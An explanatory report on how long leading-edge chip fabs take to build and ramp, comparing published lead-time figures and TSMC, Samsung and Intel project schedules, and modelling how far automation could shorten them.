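# Lead times for leading-edge chip factories and how far automation could shorten them

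## What a chip factory is and how one comes into production

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on wafers, which are thin, polished discs of silicon. Leading-edge fabs use one of the newest generations of manufacturing process, and they supply the processors in phones, servers and AI data centres. Such a fab typically takes about three to five years to go from groundbreaking to high output. Some fab owners, such as Intel and Samsung, also design chips. Others are foundries, which make chips under contract, and the largest of these is TSMC of Taiwan. Nvidia, whose processors run much of the world's AI, designs chips and leaves the making to foundries, as ASML notes in *How microchips are made*. ASML is a Dutch company that supplies fabs with the machines that print patterns on wafers.

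### From wafer to chip

A wafer is a disc sliced from a cylinder of nearly pure silicon. It is usually 300 millimetres across and holds anything from a few dozen large chips to thousands of small ones, as Li writes in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (2023). All the chips on a wafer are made together, and a diamond saw cuts them apart at the end.

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. The transistors, tiny switches that do the computing, lie at the bottom, and levels of metal wiring above them join them into circuits. To make a layer, one machine deposits a thin film over the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. In the next step, lithography, a scanner projects ultraviolet light onto the resist in the pattern of a mask, a plate that carries the layer's design at a larger scale. In the most common kind of resist, the light makes the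 exposed areas soluble, and a liquid developer washes them off. An etcher then removes the film wherever the resist is gone, using either reactive gases or a chemical bath. At some layers, an implanter also fires ions into the bare silicon to change how well it conducts. The fab strips the leftover resist, cleans the wafer and begins the next layer.

Each of these operations is a process step. A mask layer is one pass through the cycle with its own mask. Every pattern needs a separate mask, as Electronics360's *Fundamentals of lithography* (2022) explains. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and ASML notes that these must line up to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). ASML puts the number of steps at "hundreds" on one of its pages and "thousands" on another, presumably because cleans and measurements can be counted as steps or left out. A wafer has to go through the steps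 in order, and a fault in an early layer may show up only when the finished circuits are tested months later. This is much of the reason a fab is slow to start up.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the most intricate layers using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and scanners using longer, deep ultraviolet wavelengths print the rest, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. Only ASML makes EUV scanners. They steer the light with mirrors in a vacuum because, according to the company's *Lenses and mirrors*, lenses would absorb it.

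A node is one generation of manufacturing process. WikiChip's *Technology Node* defines it as a specific process together with its design rules, the constraints a chip's layout must meet for the fab to make it. TSMC's recent nodes include N3 and N2 (its "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre" processes), with A14 to follow.

Until the mid-1990s, according to Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, the node number matched both the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, and half the distance from one wire to the next (the half-pitch). Each generation made these features about 30% smaller, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and so doubled the number that fit. The two measures then diverged. Intel's 22-nanometre node of 2011 had gates 26 nanometres long and a wiring half-pitch of 40 nanometres. Today the number is a label, and a new node no longer doubles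 density. TSMC counts A14 as a full step beyond N2 and expects it to raise density by close to 20%.

A fab that opens with a new node has to get an unfamiliar sequence of steps working. At N2, for example, TSMC moved to a different kind of transistor, the nanosheet. A fab that adds capacity at an old node can instead start from a process that already runs elsewhere.

### The building, floor by floor

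Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab as a building about 70 feet (21 metres) tall with four levels, one for the cleanroom and three to support it.

The top level contains the fan deck and an open space called the interstitial. The machinery here keeps the cleanroom's air free of particles and its temperature and humidity steady. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, and according to ASML, the air in a fab is about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside.

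The cleanroom lies directly below. It holds the production machines, which the industry calls tools: scanners, etchers, furnaces, implanters, and deposition and measuring machines. Intel says its fabs typically have about 1,200 tools, and Semiconductor Digest describes larger fabs with 2,000. A single tool can cost $10–20 million, and the most expensive cost up to $400 million, according to ABM's *A phase-by-phase guide to semiconductor readiness*. Robots carry the wafers from tool to tool. Intel lays extra-thick concrete and steel under the lithography area to shield the scanners from vibration.

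The sub-fab, the level beneath the cleanroom, contains vacuum pumps, transformers, power cabinets, and scrubbers that clean the exhaust gases. At Intel's D1X fab in Oregon, it covers nearly 700,000 square feet (65,000 square metres). Intel's *A Sneak Peek at How Factories Work* (2023) puts the number of pumps and other pieces of support equipment in the tens of thousands. Large pipes on this level, called laterals, carry gases and liquids to the tools overhead and take away waste and exhaust.

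The lowest floor is the utility level, which holds the electrical panels, chillers, compressors and the mains that feed the laterals. Intel lists about 1,500 pieces of utility equipment in a typical fab. Other facilities, including substations and wastewater treatment works, are outside the building.

This vertical arrangement affects the schedule because each tool in the cleanroom connects through the floor to a column of equipment below. A tool cannot process a wafer until its power, water, gases, chemicals, exhaust and drains are all connected. This work, known as hookup, has to be done tool by tool.

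### Measuring what a fab produces

The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of new wafers that can enter the process each month. US federal rules count wafer starts per year, as in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023). The measure doesn't depend on the size of the chips, but it doesn't account for how many of them work.

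That share is the yield, which TechTarget's *semiconductor fab* defines as the percentage of functional chips among all the chips on a wafer. Test engineers measure it by touching each chip on the finished wafer with a card of tiny pins, passing signals through the chip and marking the ones that fail. The output of good chips equals wafer starts multiplied by chips per wafer and by yield. For example, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month with 60 large chips on each makes 600,000 good chips a month at a yield of 50%. Raising the yield to 80% increases that to 960,000 without any new tools.

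Volume production means that regular output for customers has begun, but a new fab at that stage is still far from full output. TSMC started volume production at N2 in the last quarter of 2025. Two quarters later, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief, Wendell Huang, reported that N2 had brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for N3. Revenue somewhat understates N2's activity, because wafers spend months in the fab before anyone pays for them, and Huang attributed that quarter's rise in inventory mainly to N2, but the gap is still large.

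Some chipmakers also announce a date for risk production, the earlier stage when they run wafers before the process has passed all its tests. TSMC plans risk production for A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

### The four stages

Construction comes first. Joycelyn Yue of the building company Skanska, writing for the industry association SEMI, describes crews erecting and enclosing the structure (the "core and shell") and then fitting it out, mostly with mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems. A large project can have around 10,000 workers on site in a day. Wachsnicht (2022), in *Closing The Loop*, treats the laterals as a separate phase between the basic building and the tools. Builders tend to count tool installation as the last phase of construction, but it involves different people and tests and is easier to follow as a separate stage. Construction, in this sense, ends when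 the building is ready for equipment, meaning the cleanroom and utilities are complete enough for tools to move in.

During tool installation, crews move each machine into place and connect it. During tool qualification, engineers adjust and test each machine until it meets its specification. Responsibility for the machine changes hands along the way, and McKinsey's *Ramping up at warp speed* advises fab managers to set the handoff points and the installation order before the work starts.

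Even when each tool meets its specifications, the process as a whole may not work. A deposition tool and an etcher can together spoil a layer if, for example, the film comes out slightly thick at the edge of the wafer, where the etch runs slightly slow. In process qualification, engineers run wafers through the entire sequence and check that the finished chips work. They also stress-test finished chips to see whether they will last. The result is a process that the fab can hold fixed and that customers are willing to buy from.

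The yield ramp follows. Yields on early wafers are often poor, so engineers trace the defects to their causes, change the process and run more wafers to see whether the change helped. Meanwhile, the fab starts more wafers as more tools become available. The ramp ends when yield and output both reach their targets.

In practice the stages overlap. Tools can arrive while crews are still finishing the cleanroom around them, and ABM describes this as the point where the building and tool schedules either line up or conflict. A company can also open a site in sections, with one part ramping up production while another waits for its machines. TSMC, for example, is bringing up N2 in multiple phases at two sites in Taiwan. Yue stresses that construction schedules have to match equipment delivery dates. If a scanner arrives before its cleanroom is ready, there is no clean place to put it, and a late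 delivery leaves an expensive room idle. Wachsnicht recommends planning backwards from tool installation.

Because the four stages overlap, adding up their durations doesn't give the total time. For the same reason, saving a month in one stage shortens the project only if the next stage was waiting for it.

A chip factory can take more than a year to reach volume production after its building is finished. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, chief executive C.C. Wei said that construction of the company's second fab in Arizona was complete. Volume production there was due in the second half of 2027. Wei said on the same call that a fab generally takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up.

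### Why the delay matters for AI

More chips allow more AI work, both in training new models and running existing ones, but chips are scarce. Wei told reporters in June 2026 that demand had outstripped what TSMC could supply and that chipmaking tools were also short, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. When TSMC decided to build another N3 fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, it scheduled production for the first half of 2028, as Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. AI may in time help to build the fabs. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a loop in which AI and robots would build chip factories, the chips would be used to train and run better AI, and the better AI would design better robots to build more factories. The speed of such a loop depends on its slowest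 step. Forethought puts the main delay in improving AI through software alone at about three months, the time it takes to train a new model, whereas the loop through chip production must wait years for new fabs unless AI also finds ways to build them faster.

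## How lead time is measured and what sets its length

Published lead times for fabs run from 19 months to seven years. Most of that spread comes from people timing different things, though the fabs themselves also differ.

### Where the clock starts and stops

SEMI's *Fab Reports* (2022), which describes the association's commercial data on fabs, lists the milestones in order: planned, groundbreaking, construction, equipping, first silicon and volume production. Lead time can be measured from one of the early milestones to one of the later ones.

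The earliest point from which lead time can be measured is the announcement, but this is a poor starting point because companies announce fabs at very different stages. Under the definitions in *The chip landscape*, the OECD's fab database lists a fab as planned whether construction is due to begin next quarter or in more than five years. Measuring from the permit application includes design and approvals, which can add more than a year. Groundbreaking is easy to date, and measuring from it excludes the period when a project exists only on paper.

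Lead time can be measured to several end points, and the earliest is "ready for equipment". Colin Featherstone writes in *Closing The Loop* that a fab reaches this point when the cleanroom has met its specified cleanliness and the points where tools will connect to the utilities have passed their quality checks. Construction companies like to quote this date because most of their work is done by then. Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, advertises 18 and 22 months for two buildings at a Singapore plant that makes blank wafers.

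First silicon is the first batch of wafers to go through the whole production flow, which a fab runs to check its tools and process. "First wafer" can mean either the day a wafer enters the flow or the day it comes out, which are months apart at the leading edge. Volume production follows first silicon, and then full capacity, when all the planned tools are running and output has reached its target. "Lead time" on its own means the time from groundbreaking to volume production.

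Databases differ in how they define the stages of a fab project. The OECD counts a finished building that is still receiving its tools as "under construction", and a fab running its first test wafers as "in production". SEMI's World Fab Forecast lists separate dates for equipment, first silicon and production.

A long gap between two dates may also reflect a weak market rather than slow construction. Chip demand is cyclical and tools are the largest part of a fab's cost, so owners sometimes leave a finished shell empty during a downturn, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*.

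### What the published figures count

The largest set of historical figures is in *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. VerWey took 635 fabs from SEMI's database, all built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, and counted the days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 682 days, or about 22 months. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), Europe and the Middle East (690), China (701), the Americas (736) and Southeast Asia (781).

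The 736 days cover the Americas as a whole, although most of the fabs there are in the United States. For the US alone, VerWey's average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. The later average covers only 22 fabs, compared with 55 for the earlier one, and the comparison doesn't correct for changes in fab size or complexity. VerWey attributes slow building in the US partly to permits, but the count begins at construction, so the 918 days exclude any delay in getting permission to break ground.

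These averages include fabs of every size and generation, so they are only a rough guide to the leading edge. They also leave out expansions of existing fabs, which VerWey notes are common at Samsung and TSMC. Larger fabs seem to take longer in Taiwan, where the four new fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month took 731 days on average, 77 more than Taiwanese fabs overall.

According to *Global Delivery of Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities*, the industry required projects to reach their first wafer start in 23 months in 1997 and expected that to fall to 13 months by 2006. VerWey measures to a later endpoint, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but VerWey's averages for the US and Taiwan rose overall. Taiwan's went from 610 days in the 1990s to 703 in the 2000s before falling to 642.

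Exyte's figures are more recent and count from an earlier stage of the project. Its *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives an average of 19 months in Taiwan "from permitting and design to handover". The company puts the US at 38 months, and Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* breaks both totals down. Construction starts in month 6 and lasts 13 months in Taiwan, while in the US it starts in month 14 and lasts 24 months. The US therefore takes 8 months longer before construction and 11 months longer during it. Permitting is one cause of the difference. Exyte also cites Taiwanese crews' round-the-clock work and their experience, which lets them build from much less detailed drawings.

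It is less clear what Exyte counts as the finish. Semiconductor Digest, reporting a talk by the company's Herbert Blaschitz, describes it as the time when a fab can start wafer production, which would mean that the tools were already installed and working. Exyte's own word, "handover", more naturally means the point at which the builder passes the facility to its owner. VerWey's data favour this second reading. In the 2010s, Taiwanese fabs took about 21 months from the start of construction to production, 8 months more than Exyte's 13. American fabs took about 30 months, 6 more than Exyte's 24. The extra months would be for installing tools and getting the process to work. This is an inference, because the two sources cover different fabs, but the 19 months for Taiwan probably covers only the time to get a building, before chip production starts.

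TSMC's figures cover the time to the end of the production ramp. In April 2026, C.C. Wei estimated two to three years to build a fab and one to two to ramp up production, or three to five years in total. He was answering an earnings-call question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a rival chip factory, and as head of the leading foundry he has a reason to tell investors that newcomers face "no shortcuts". Still, his estimate of the building time agrees with other evidence. Semiconductor Engineering gives two to three years from groundbreaking to first silicon, and the four large Taiwanese fabs in VerWey's data averaged 24 months to production.

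| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, world average | Construction start | Production | 22 months |
| Exyte, Taiwan | Permitting and design | Handover | 19 months |
| Tom's Hardware, Exyte's US figure | Permitting and design | Probably handover | 38 months |
| Semiconductor Engineering | Groundbreaking | First silicon | 2–3 years |
| TSMC, April 2026 | Start of building | End of ramp | 3–5 years |
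| TSMC, July 2026 | Start of node development | End of ramp | 5–7 years |

### Building a fab and developing a node

The longest figure in the table comes from July 2026, when Wei told investors that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new technology such as A14, build the capacity for it and ramp it up. That figure is longer than the three to five years given in April because it includes the research that produces the node.

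Subtracting one range from the other suggests about two years for development, but the real time is probably longer because a company can construct the building while its researchers are still working on the process. TSMC's A14 process is at that stage. In July, TSMC reported that A14 test chips already had a yield close to 90% on a 256-megabit block of memory, a regular grid of cells that makes faults easy to locate.

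A company that only wants more chips of an existing kind does not need to develop a new node. N3 has been in volume production since late 2022, and TSMC is now adding three more N3 fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. The range of three to five years applies to these fabs. It would also apply if the AI industry needed many more of today's processors, but an industry waiting for better processors would have to wait for the new node as well. Developing the node and building the fab are hardest to separate in the first fabs for a new node. TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for those fabs because the early ramp needs close work with its research teams.

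Chipmakers can add some capacity without a new building. TSMC is converting tools from its older N5 process to make N3 wafers, and the lead time for the conversion depends only on the tools and the process.

### The critical path

A fab project consists of many thousands of tasks, most of which can run alongside others. The longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another is called the critical path. According to *Ten Best Practices*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), it determines the earliest date a project can finish.

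Suppose that, once the shell is up, one crew needs eight months to fit out the cleanroom and another needs ten months to build the substation. Tools can't start up until both are done. Finishing the cleanroom three months sooner saves no time overall, because the substation still takes ten months. Finishing the substation three months sooner saves only two months, because the cleanroom then finishes last. Speeding up one task can shift the critical path to another, so the months a technology saves on a single task are a poor guide to how much it shortens the whole project.

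Featherstone says the critical path for a fab should run through the first tool's utility connection point, where the builders' work meets the tool installers'. According to Exyte's *How a semiconductor fab becomes real*, the last steps start with engineers testing the building's systems under load. Only then do crews hook up the tools and begin the production ramp.

Fab builders routinely shorten the schedule by starting construction before the design is complete. They release the drawings for the foundations first, then those for the shell, the interiors and finally the utilities that serve the tools. This fits Exyte's figures, in which permitting and design take 14 to 20 months in the US but construction starts in month 14. Overlapping the tasks can lead to rework, because if the owner changes the tool list after crews have laid the pipes, some of the pipes have to be removed.

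### Three kinds of minimum time

Overlapping tasks and working faster can shorten lead time only so far, because some waits don't shrink when people or machines speed up. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do), lists several as inherent time constants: concrete curing, burn-in testing of equipment, failures that appear only with time, and reliability qualification. These waits are not all fixed in the same way, and the differences greatly affect what advanced AI could do about them.

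A physical minimum is a time set by physics or chemistry that no method can shorten. For example, many tools work in a vacuum, and a chamber can't empty faster than gas molecules can fly out of it, at several hundred metres a second. For a chamber a metre across, that limit is a small fraction of a second. Real chambers take far longer to pump down, because pumps have limited capacity and water keeps coming off the walls. The physical minimum may therefore be far shorter than the time engineers wait in practice.

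A current-method minimum is the shortest time possible with today's materials, tools and process. The curing time of concrete is an example. Builders conventionally judge ordinary concrete by its strength after 28 days, and better planning doesn't make a given mix harden sooner. But a different mix can harden faster, and builders can use parts that were cast and cured off site in a factory beforehand. Getting below the minimum requires redesigning the job, which also takes time.

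A risk-set minimum is a wait that exists because someone wants proof. In reliability qualification, for example, engineers stress finished chips for weeks to find out whether they will last for years. A fab could ship the chips without waiting, but its customers would have to accept a higher chance of failures in service. A phone maker might judge that risk differently from a buyer of AI processors in a shortage. AI could shorten this kind of wait if it predicted failures well enough, and customers trusted the predictions enough to ask for less testing.

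### A 48-month baseline

The illustrative baseline below uses round figures to show how savings in one stage affect the total. It doesn't describe any actual fab.

| Stage | Months | Ends in month | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 20 | 20 | Ready for equipment |
| Tool installation and qualification | 10 | 30 | Tools ready |
| Process qualification | 6 | 36 | Volume production |
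| Ramp to full output | 12 | 48 | Full output |

Each figure counts only the months that a stage adds to the critical path. Tool installation may well begin before month 20 and continue after month 30, but overlapping work doesn't count twice. The construction time is between Exyte's 13 months for Taiwan and 24 for the US, and the total is in the middle of Wei's three to five years. The 36 months to volume production are well above VerWey's average of 22, which includes many smaller and simpler fabs. The owner of this fab could truthfully quote a lead time of 20, 36 or 48 months, depending on which milestone counts as the end.

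Now suppose that some technology speeds up one or more of the stages. The new total is:

**new total = sum over stages of max(minimum time, old time ÷ speed-up)**

Each stage's new time is its old time divided by the speed-up, or the stage's minimum if that is longer. The new lead time is the sum of these stage times.

If construction alone became ten times faster, with no minimum time, it would take 2 months instead of 20, and the total would fall from 48 months to 2 + 10 + 6 + 12 = 30. The whole project would be only 1.6 times as fast, even though construction is the longest stage. Instant construction would save just 2 more months, while doubling the speed of all four stages would bring the total down to 24. Minimum times reduce the gain further. If construction could not take less than 6 months, the total would be 34 months instead of 30.

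The formula assumes that nothing outside the four stages causes a delay, which is optimistic when one stage becomes much shorter. Suppose the tools take 18 months to arrive and the owner orders them at groundbreaking. In the baseline, they arrive two months before the building is ready, so they cause no delay. If construction took only 2 months, the building would stand empty until month 18, and the factory would reach full output in month 46. Ordering the tools 16 months before groundbreaking would bring the lead time back to 30 months, but the owner would still wait 46 months between placing the order and reaching full output.

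## Schedules of actual fab projects

TSMC's fastest recent fab reached volume production 28 months after groundbreaking. Under the schedule Intel set in 2025, its Ohio fab will take at least seven years. Crews worked at different speeds, but much of the gap is time the owners spent waiting for customers, money or a permit. Better planning and robots could shorten the work but would do little about a shortage of customers.

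| Project | Announced | Groundbreaking | Tools move in | Volume production | Months from groundbreaking to volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, phase 1 (Tainan) | 2017 | Jan 2018 | Early 2019 | Q2 2020 | 28 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | Nov 2021 | Apr 2022 | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 | 32 |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | Apr 2021 | Dec 2022 | Q4 2024 | 43 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Dec 2022 | By Dec 2022 | Jul–Oct 2026 | Q3 2027 (planned) | At least 56 |
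| TSMC Arizona, third fab | Apr 2024 | Apr 2025 | Sep 2027 (planned) | By end of decade (planned) | Up to 56 |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth fab | Mar 2025 | Apr 2026 | – | – | – |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Mar 2025 | 4 Dec 2026 | – | – | – |
| Intel Fab 52 (Arizona) | Mar 2021 | Sep 2021 | – | Late 2025 | About 50 |
| Samsung Taylor (Texas) | Nov 2021 | First half of 2022 | – | 2026 (target set in 2024) | 43–59 |
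| Intel Ohio, first fab | Jan 2022 | Sep 2022 | – | 2030–31 (target set in 2025) | 88–111 |
| Terafab (Texas) | Mar 2026 | Aug 2026 | – | Q3 2028 (planned) | 24 |

Where a company gives only the quarter of a milestone, the count uses the middle of that quarter, so a total can be off by a month or two. A dash means the milestone has no firm date.

### Fab 18, the fast reference

TSMC chose the Southern Taiwan Science Park for Fab 18 in 2017, according to eTeknix's *TSMC Starts Building Fab 18 for 5nm Production*. When the company broke ground on 26 January 2018, it planned to start moving tools into the first phase in the first quarter of 2019 and to reach volume production in early 2020 (TSMC, 2018).

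It came close to both dates. Cutress (2020), in *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*, writes that tool installation began a year after groundbreaking and that crews installed more than 1,300 tools in eight months, or more than five a day. In its 2020 annual report, TSMC dates volume production to the second quarter of 2020.

Fab 18 took about 12 months from groundbreaking to its first tools and another 16 to reach volume production. The 48-month baseline allows 20 and 16 months for these steps, so all of Fab 18's advantage over the baseline is in construction. The 16 months are still impressive, because Fab 18 was the first fab to make N5 chips in volume and had no older N5 line to copy.

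The 12-month figure may slightly understate how long the work took. A reader commenting under Cutress's article said that the contractor, Dacin, had already done a lot of work on the site before the groundbreaking ceremony. The reader gave no evidence, but an owner can clear and level land before holding a ceremony.

TSMC also staggered construction at the site. It planned to start the second phase in the third quarter of 2018 and the third phase a year later, so crews could move from one building to the next. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) announced that N3 volume production had started at Fab 18 and that the structure of the eighth phase had reached its full height. Each phase has 58,000 square metres of cleanroom, about twice as much as a standard logic fab. The eight phases gave builders five years of nearly identical work in one place, which few other owners can offer.

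As usual, output kept growing after volume production began. Cutress estimated from TSMC's slides that N5 would make up about 11% of the company's 2020 wafers at 16 nanometres and below. TSMC expected N5 output to double in 2021 and to reach three times the 2020 level in 2022. Part of the 2021 increase came from having a full year of production after a partial one, but the 2022 increase shows that the company was still adding capacity four years after groundbreaking.

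TSMC's latest plan for Tainan looks faster still. The company announced an additional N3 fab there in October 2026, according to *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language transcript published by 张雅琦. It plans to start production in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months later. If crews were starting on bare ground, the fab would take at least eight months less than Fab 18. It seems more likely that TSMC had a site, or even part of a building, ready before the announcement.

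### Kumamoto: quick building abroad

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is the best evidence that the company can build quickly outside Taiwan. TSMC and Sony announced the project in November 2021 and aimed to start production by the end of 2024. Construction began in April 2022, with crews working around the clock, and they started moving in tools 18 months later. The fab began volume production in December 2024, meeting its original target.

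The fab uses 28/22-nanometre and 16/12-nanometre processes, which aren't leading-edge. They need no EUV scanners and far fewer steps than N5 or N3, and TSMC had been running them in Taiwan for years. Both advantages probably helped most after the tools arrived, when the fab took only 14 months to reach volume production.

The building took 18 months until the first tools arrived, compared with 12 for Fab 18. That was only two months faster than TSMC's first fab in Arizona, which the press has treated as a cautionary tale. The schedules of the two overseas projects diverged mostly after tools began to arrive.

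### The first Arizona fab and the "five years"

TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020. In its annual report for that year, TSMC described a fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, with construction to start in 2021 and production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021. TSMC held a ceremony for the first batch of tools on 6 December 2022 (TSMC, 2022). The fab entered volume production in the last quarter of 2024, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

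That makes 20 months to the first tools and another 23 to volume production, or 43 in total. Fab 18 was 8 months faster to the first tools and 7 months faster from there to volume production. The Arizona fab's size and process don't explain the difference. It was smaller than Fab 18, whose first three phases TSMC expected to make more than a million wafers a year together, or roughly 28,000 a month each. It also runs N4, a close variant of the N5 process that Fab 18 had been using since 2020.

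TSMC displayed six tools at the December 2022 event, which was partly a show for the visiting US president. Installation in earnest may have started somewhat later, which would move a few months from the second part of the schedule to the first without changing the total.

TSMC planned for some of the extra time from the start. An item in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* says the company normally takes two years to build and equip a fab in Asia. It also mentions reports that tool installation in Arizona would slip from late in the third quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023, and production from the first quarter of 2024 to the second half of that year. Starting production in the first quarter of 2024 would already have taken 34 months from groundbreaking, 6 months longer than Fab 18, and the start then slipped by about 9 more months.

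Those early reports blamed labour shortages caused by the pandemic. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025, citing a lack of skilled tool installers, which local unions disputed. The US Commerce Department, which helped to fund the project, still expected production by the first half of 2025, according to NIST's *TSMC Arizona*. The fab started production earlier than that, just within TSMC's original public target of 2024.

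Press accounts often give a much longer figure. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, describes the site as entering a new phase "after five years of construction". That is correct for the whole campus, where crews had been at work for a little over five years by July 2026, but the first fab took about three years and seven months from groundbreaking to volume production, or four and a half years from the announcement. Work continued because TSMC kept adding fabs. On its page about the site, TSMC puts the investment at $265 billion, up from $12 billion in 2020.

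### Are the later Arizona fabs faster?

The second Arizona fab has a longer lead time than the first when measured from groundbreaking, but a much shorter one when measured from the arrival of the tools.

TSMC had already begun building the second fab when it announced the project in December 2022, and it planned to start N3 production there in 2026. The target later moved to 2028, the date on the Commerce Department's page, and in January 2026 TSMC brought it forward to the second half of 2027. By October 2026 the company expected to start in the third quarter of 2027, a date that EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) repeated in December. If TSMC meets that date, the fab will have taken at least 56 months, 13 more than the first.

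The tools took a long time to arrive. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion* (2025) reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in April 2025 that the company had finished building the second fab. That December, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) cited a Nikkei report that installation would begin between July and September 2026. Chen's article gave a slightly later date for the move-in, the fourth quarter. On the October call, TSMC said it was moving in and installing tools.

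The 56 months therefore divide into about 28 for construction, 15 to 18 between the end of construction and the first tools, and 10 to 13 from the first tools to volume production. That last stage took 23 months at the first fab, roughly twice as long. The shorter time agrees with the Nikkei report that qualifying the lines and ramping up takes up to a year once the tools are in place. TSMC also has advantages in Arizona that it lacked in 2022, including trained staff, a working fab next door and an N3 process that has run in Taiwan for years. However, the 10 to 13 months are only planned, and the first fab fell behind its early plans.

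The third fab shows no sign of faster construction either. TSMC broke ground on it at the end of April 2025, on the 100th day of President Trump's administration, as Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reports. Chen gives September 2027 for the start of tool move-in. That would be 29 months after groundbreaking, compared with 20 for the first fab. (Some reports give an earlier date by mistake. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) has tools going into the third fab in 2026, but the transcript of the call assigns that date to the second.)

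TSMC has promised only that the third fab will be in production by the end of the decade. If the stage after tool move-in took about a year, as planned for the second fab, volume production would begin around September 2028. At the first fab's pace, it would begin in August 2029. The slower pace can't be ruled out, because the fab will use the newer N2 and A16 processes, and A16 adds power delivery through the back of the wafer.

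TSMC's fourth and fifth Arizona fabs have no public production dates. TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that it had begun the initial stages of construction on the fourth, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). It broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026. The announcement gave no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

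### Waiting for customers, money and permits

The gap of 15 to 18 months at the second Arizona fab looks like waiting, and TSMC's statements support that reading. Wei attributed the earlier production date to strong demand from customers. In January 2026 he said TSMC was bringing forward fab schedules "to the extent possible" in both Taiwan and Arizona, which it could do only if the old schedules had some slack. When an analyst on TSMC's July call asked about the timing of further Arizona fabs, Wei said it would depend on the market.

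The gap may not have been entirely idle. GeekRadar describes the 2025 milestone as the completion of the structure, so crews may have spent part of the following year fitting out the cleanroom and its utilities. Work on the second fab took 38 to 41 months, slightly less than on the first, if the whole gap was idle, but much longer if work continued throughout.

TSMC handles other overseas fabs the same way. By January 2026 it had started building a second fab in Kumamoto but hadn't fixed the process or ramp schedule, which would depend on customers' needs and market conditions. By October it had assigned the fab the N3 process and a production date of 2028.

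Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, is a clearer case of a delay caused by a lack of customers. When Samsung announced the fab in November 2021, it planned to break ground in the first half of 2022 and start operating in the second half of 2024. By April 2024, when the company agreed preliminary funding terms with the US government, the target for production had moved to 2026. Nikkei reported in July 2025 that Samsung was delaying completion of the fab because it had no customers for its output. Later that month Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla, and Elon Musk said that the Taylor fab would make Tesla's next generation of AI chips. Construction speed explains little of the delay, since the building was mostly finished long before customers had ordered enough chips to fill it.

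Shortages of both money and customers delayed Intel's project in Ohio. Intel announced the project in January 2022 and hoped to start production in 2025. In the summer of 2022 it postponed the groundbreaking ceremony while Congress argued over subsidies for chipmakers, and it held the ceremony that September. In February 2025 Intel moved the completion of the first fab to 2030 and the start of operations to 2030 or 2031. Intel said it wanted to match its spending to demand and could speed up again if customers appeared. It slowed the work further in July 2025.

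The reason for the long schedule at Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona is harder to identify. Intel announced the fab in March 2021, broke ground that September and originally planned to start production in 2024. It ran the first wafers there in early 2025, declared the fab operational in October and began volume production late that year, about 50 months after groundbreaking. During those years Intel was still developing 18A, a new process that changed both the transistor and the way power reaches it. It was also cutting spending, and its policy was to build shells early and equip them only when it saw demand. Either a late process or Intel's caution about spending could explain a long gap between the shell and the first chips, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which determined the schedule.

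The effect of permits is easier to see. TSMC started work on its third Arizona fab within hours of receiving the permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*, so the permit was the last thing holding up the start. In April 2025 Wei expected to begin building the fourth fab that year, but TSMC was still applying for permits in January 2026, and construction started that spring. The table's totals leave out these permit delays because they come before groundbreaking.

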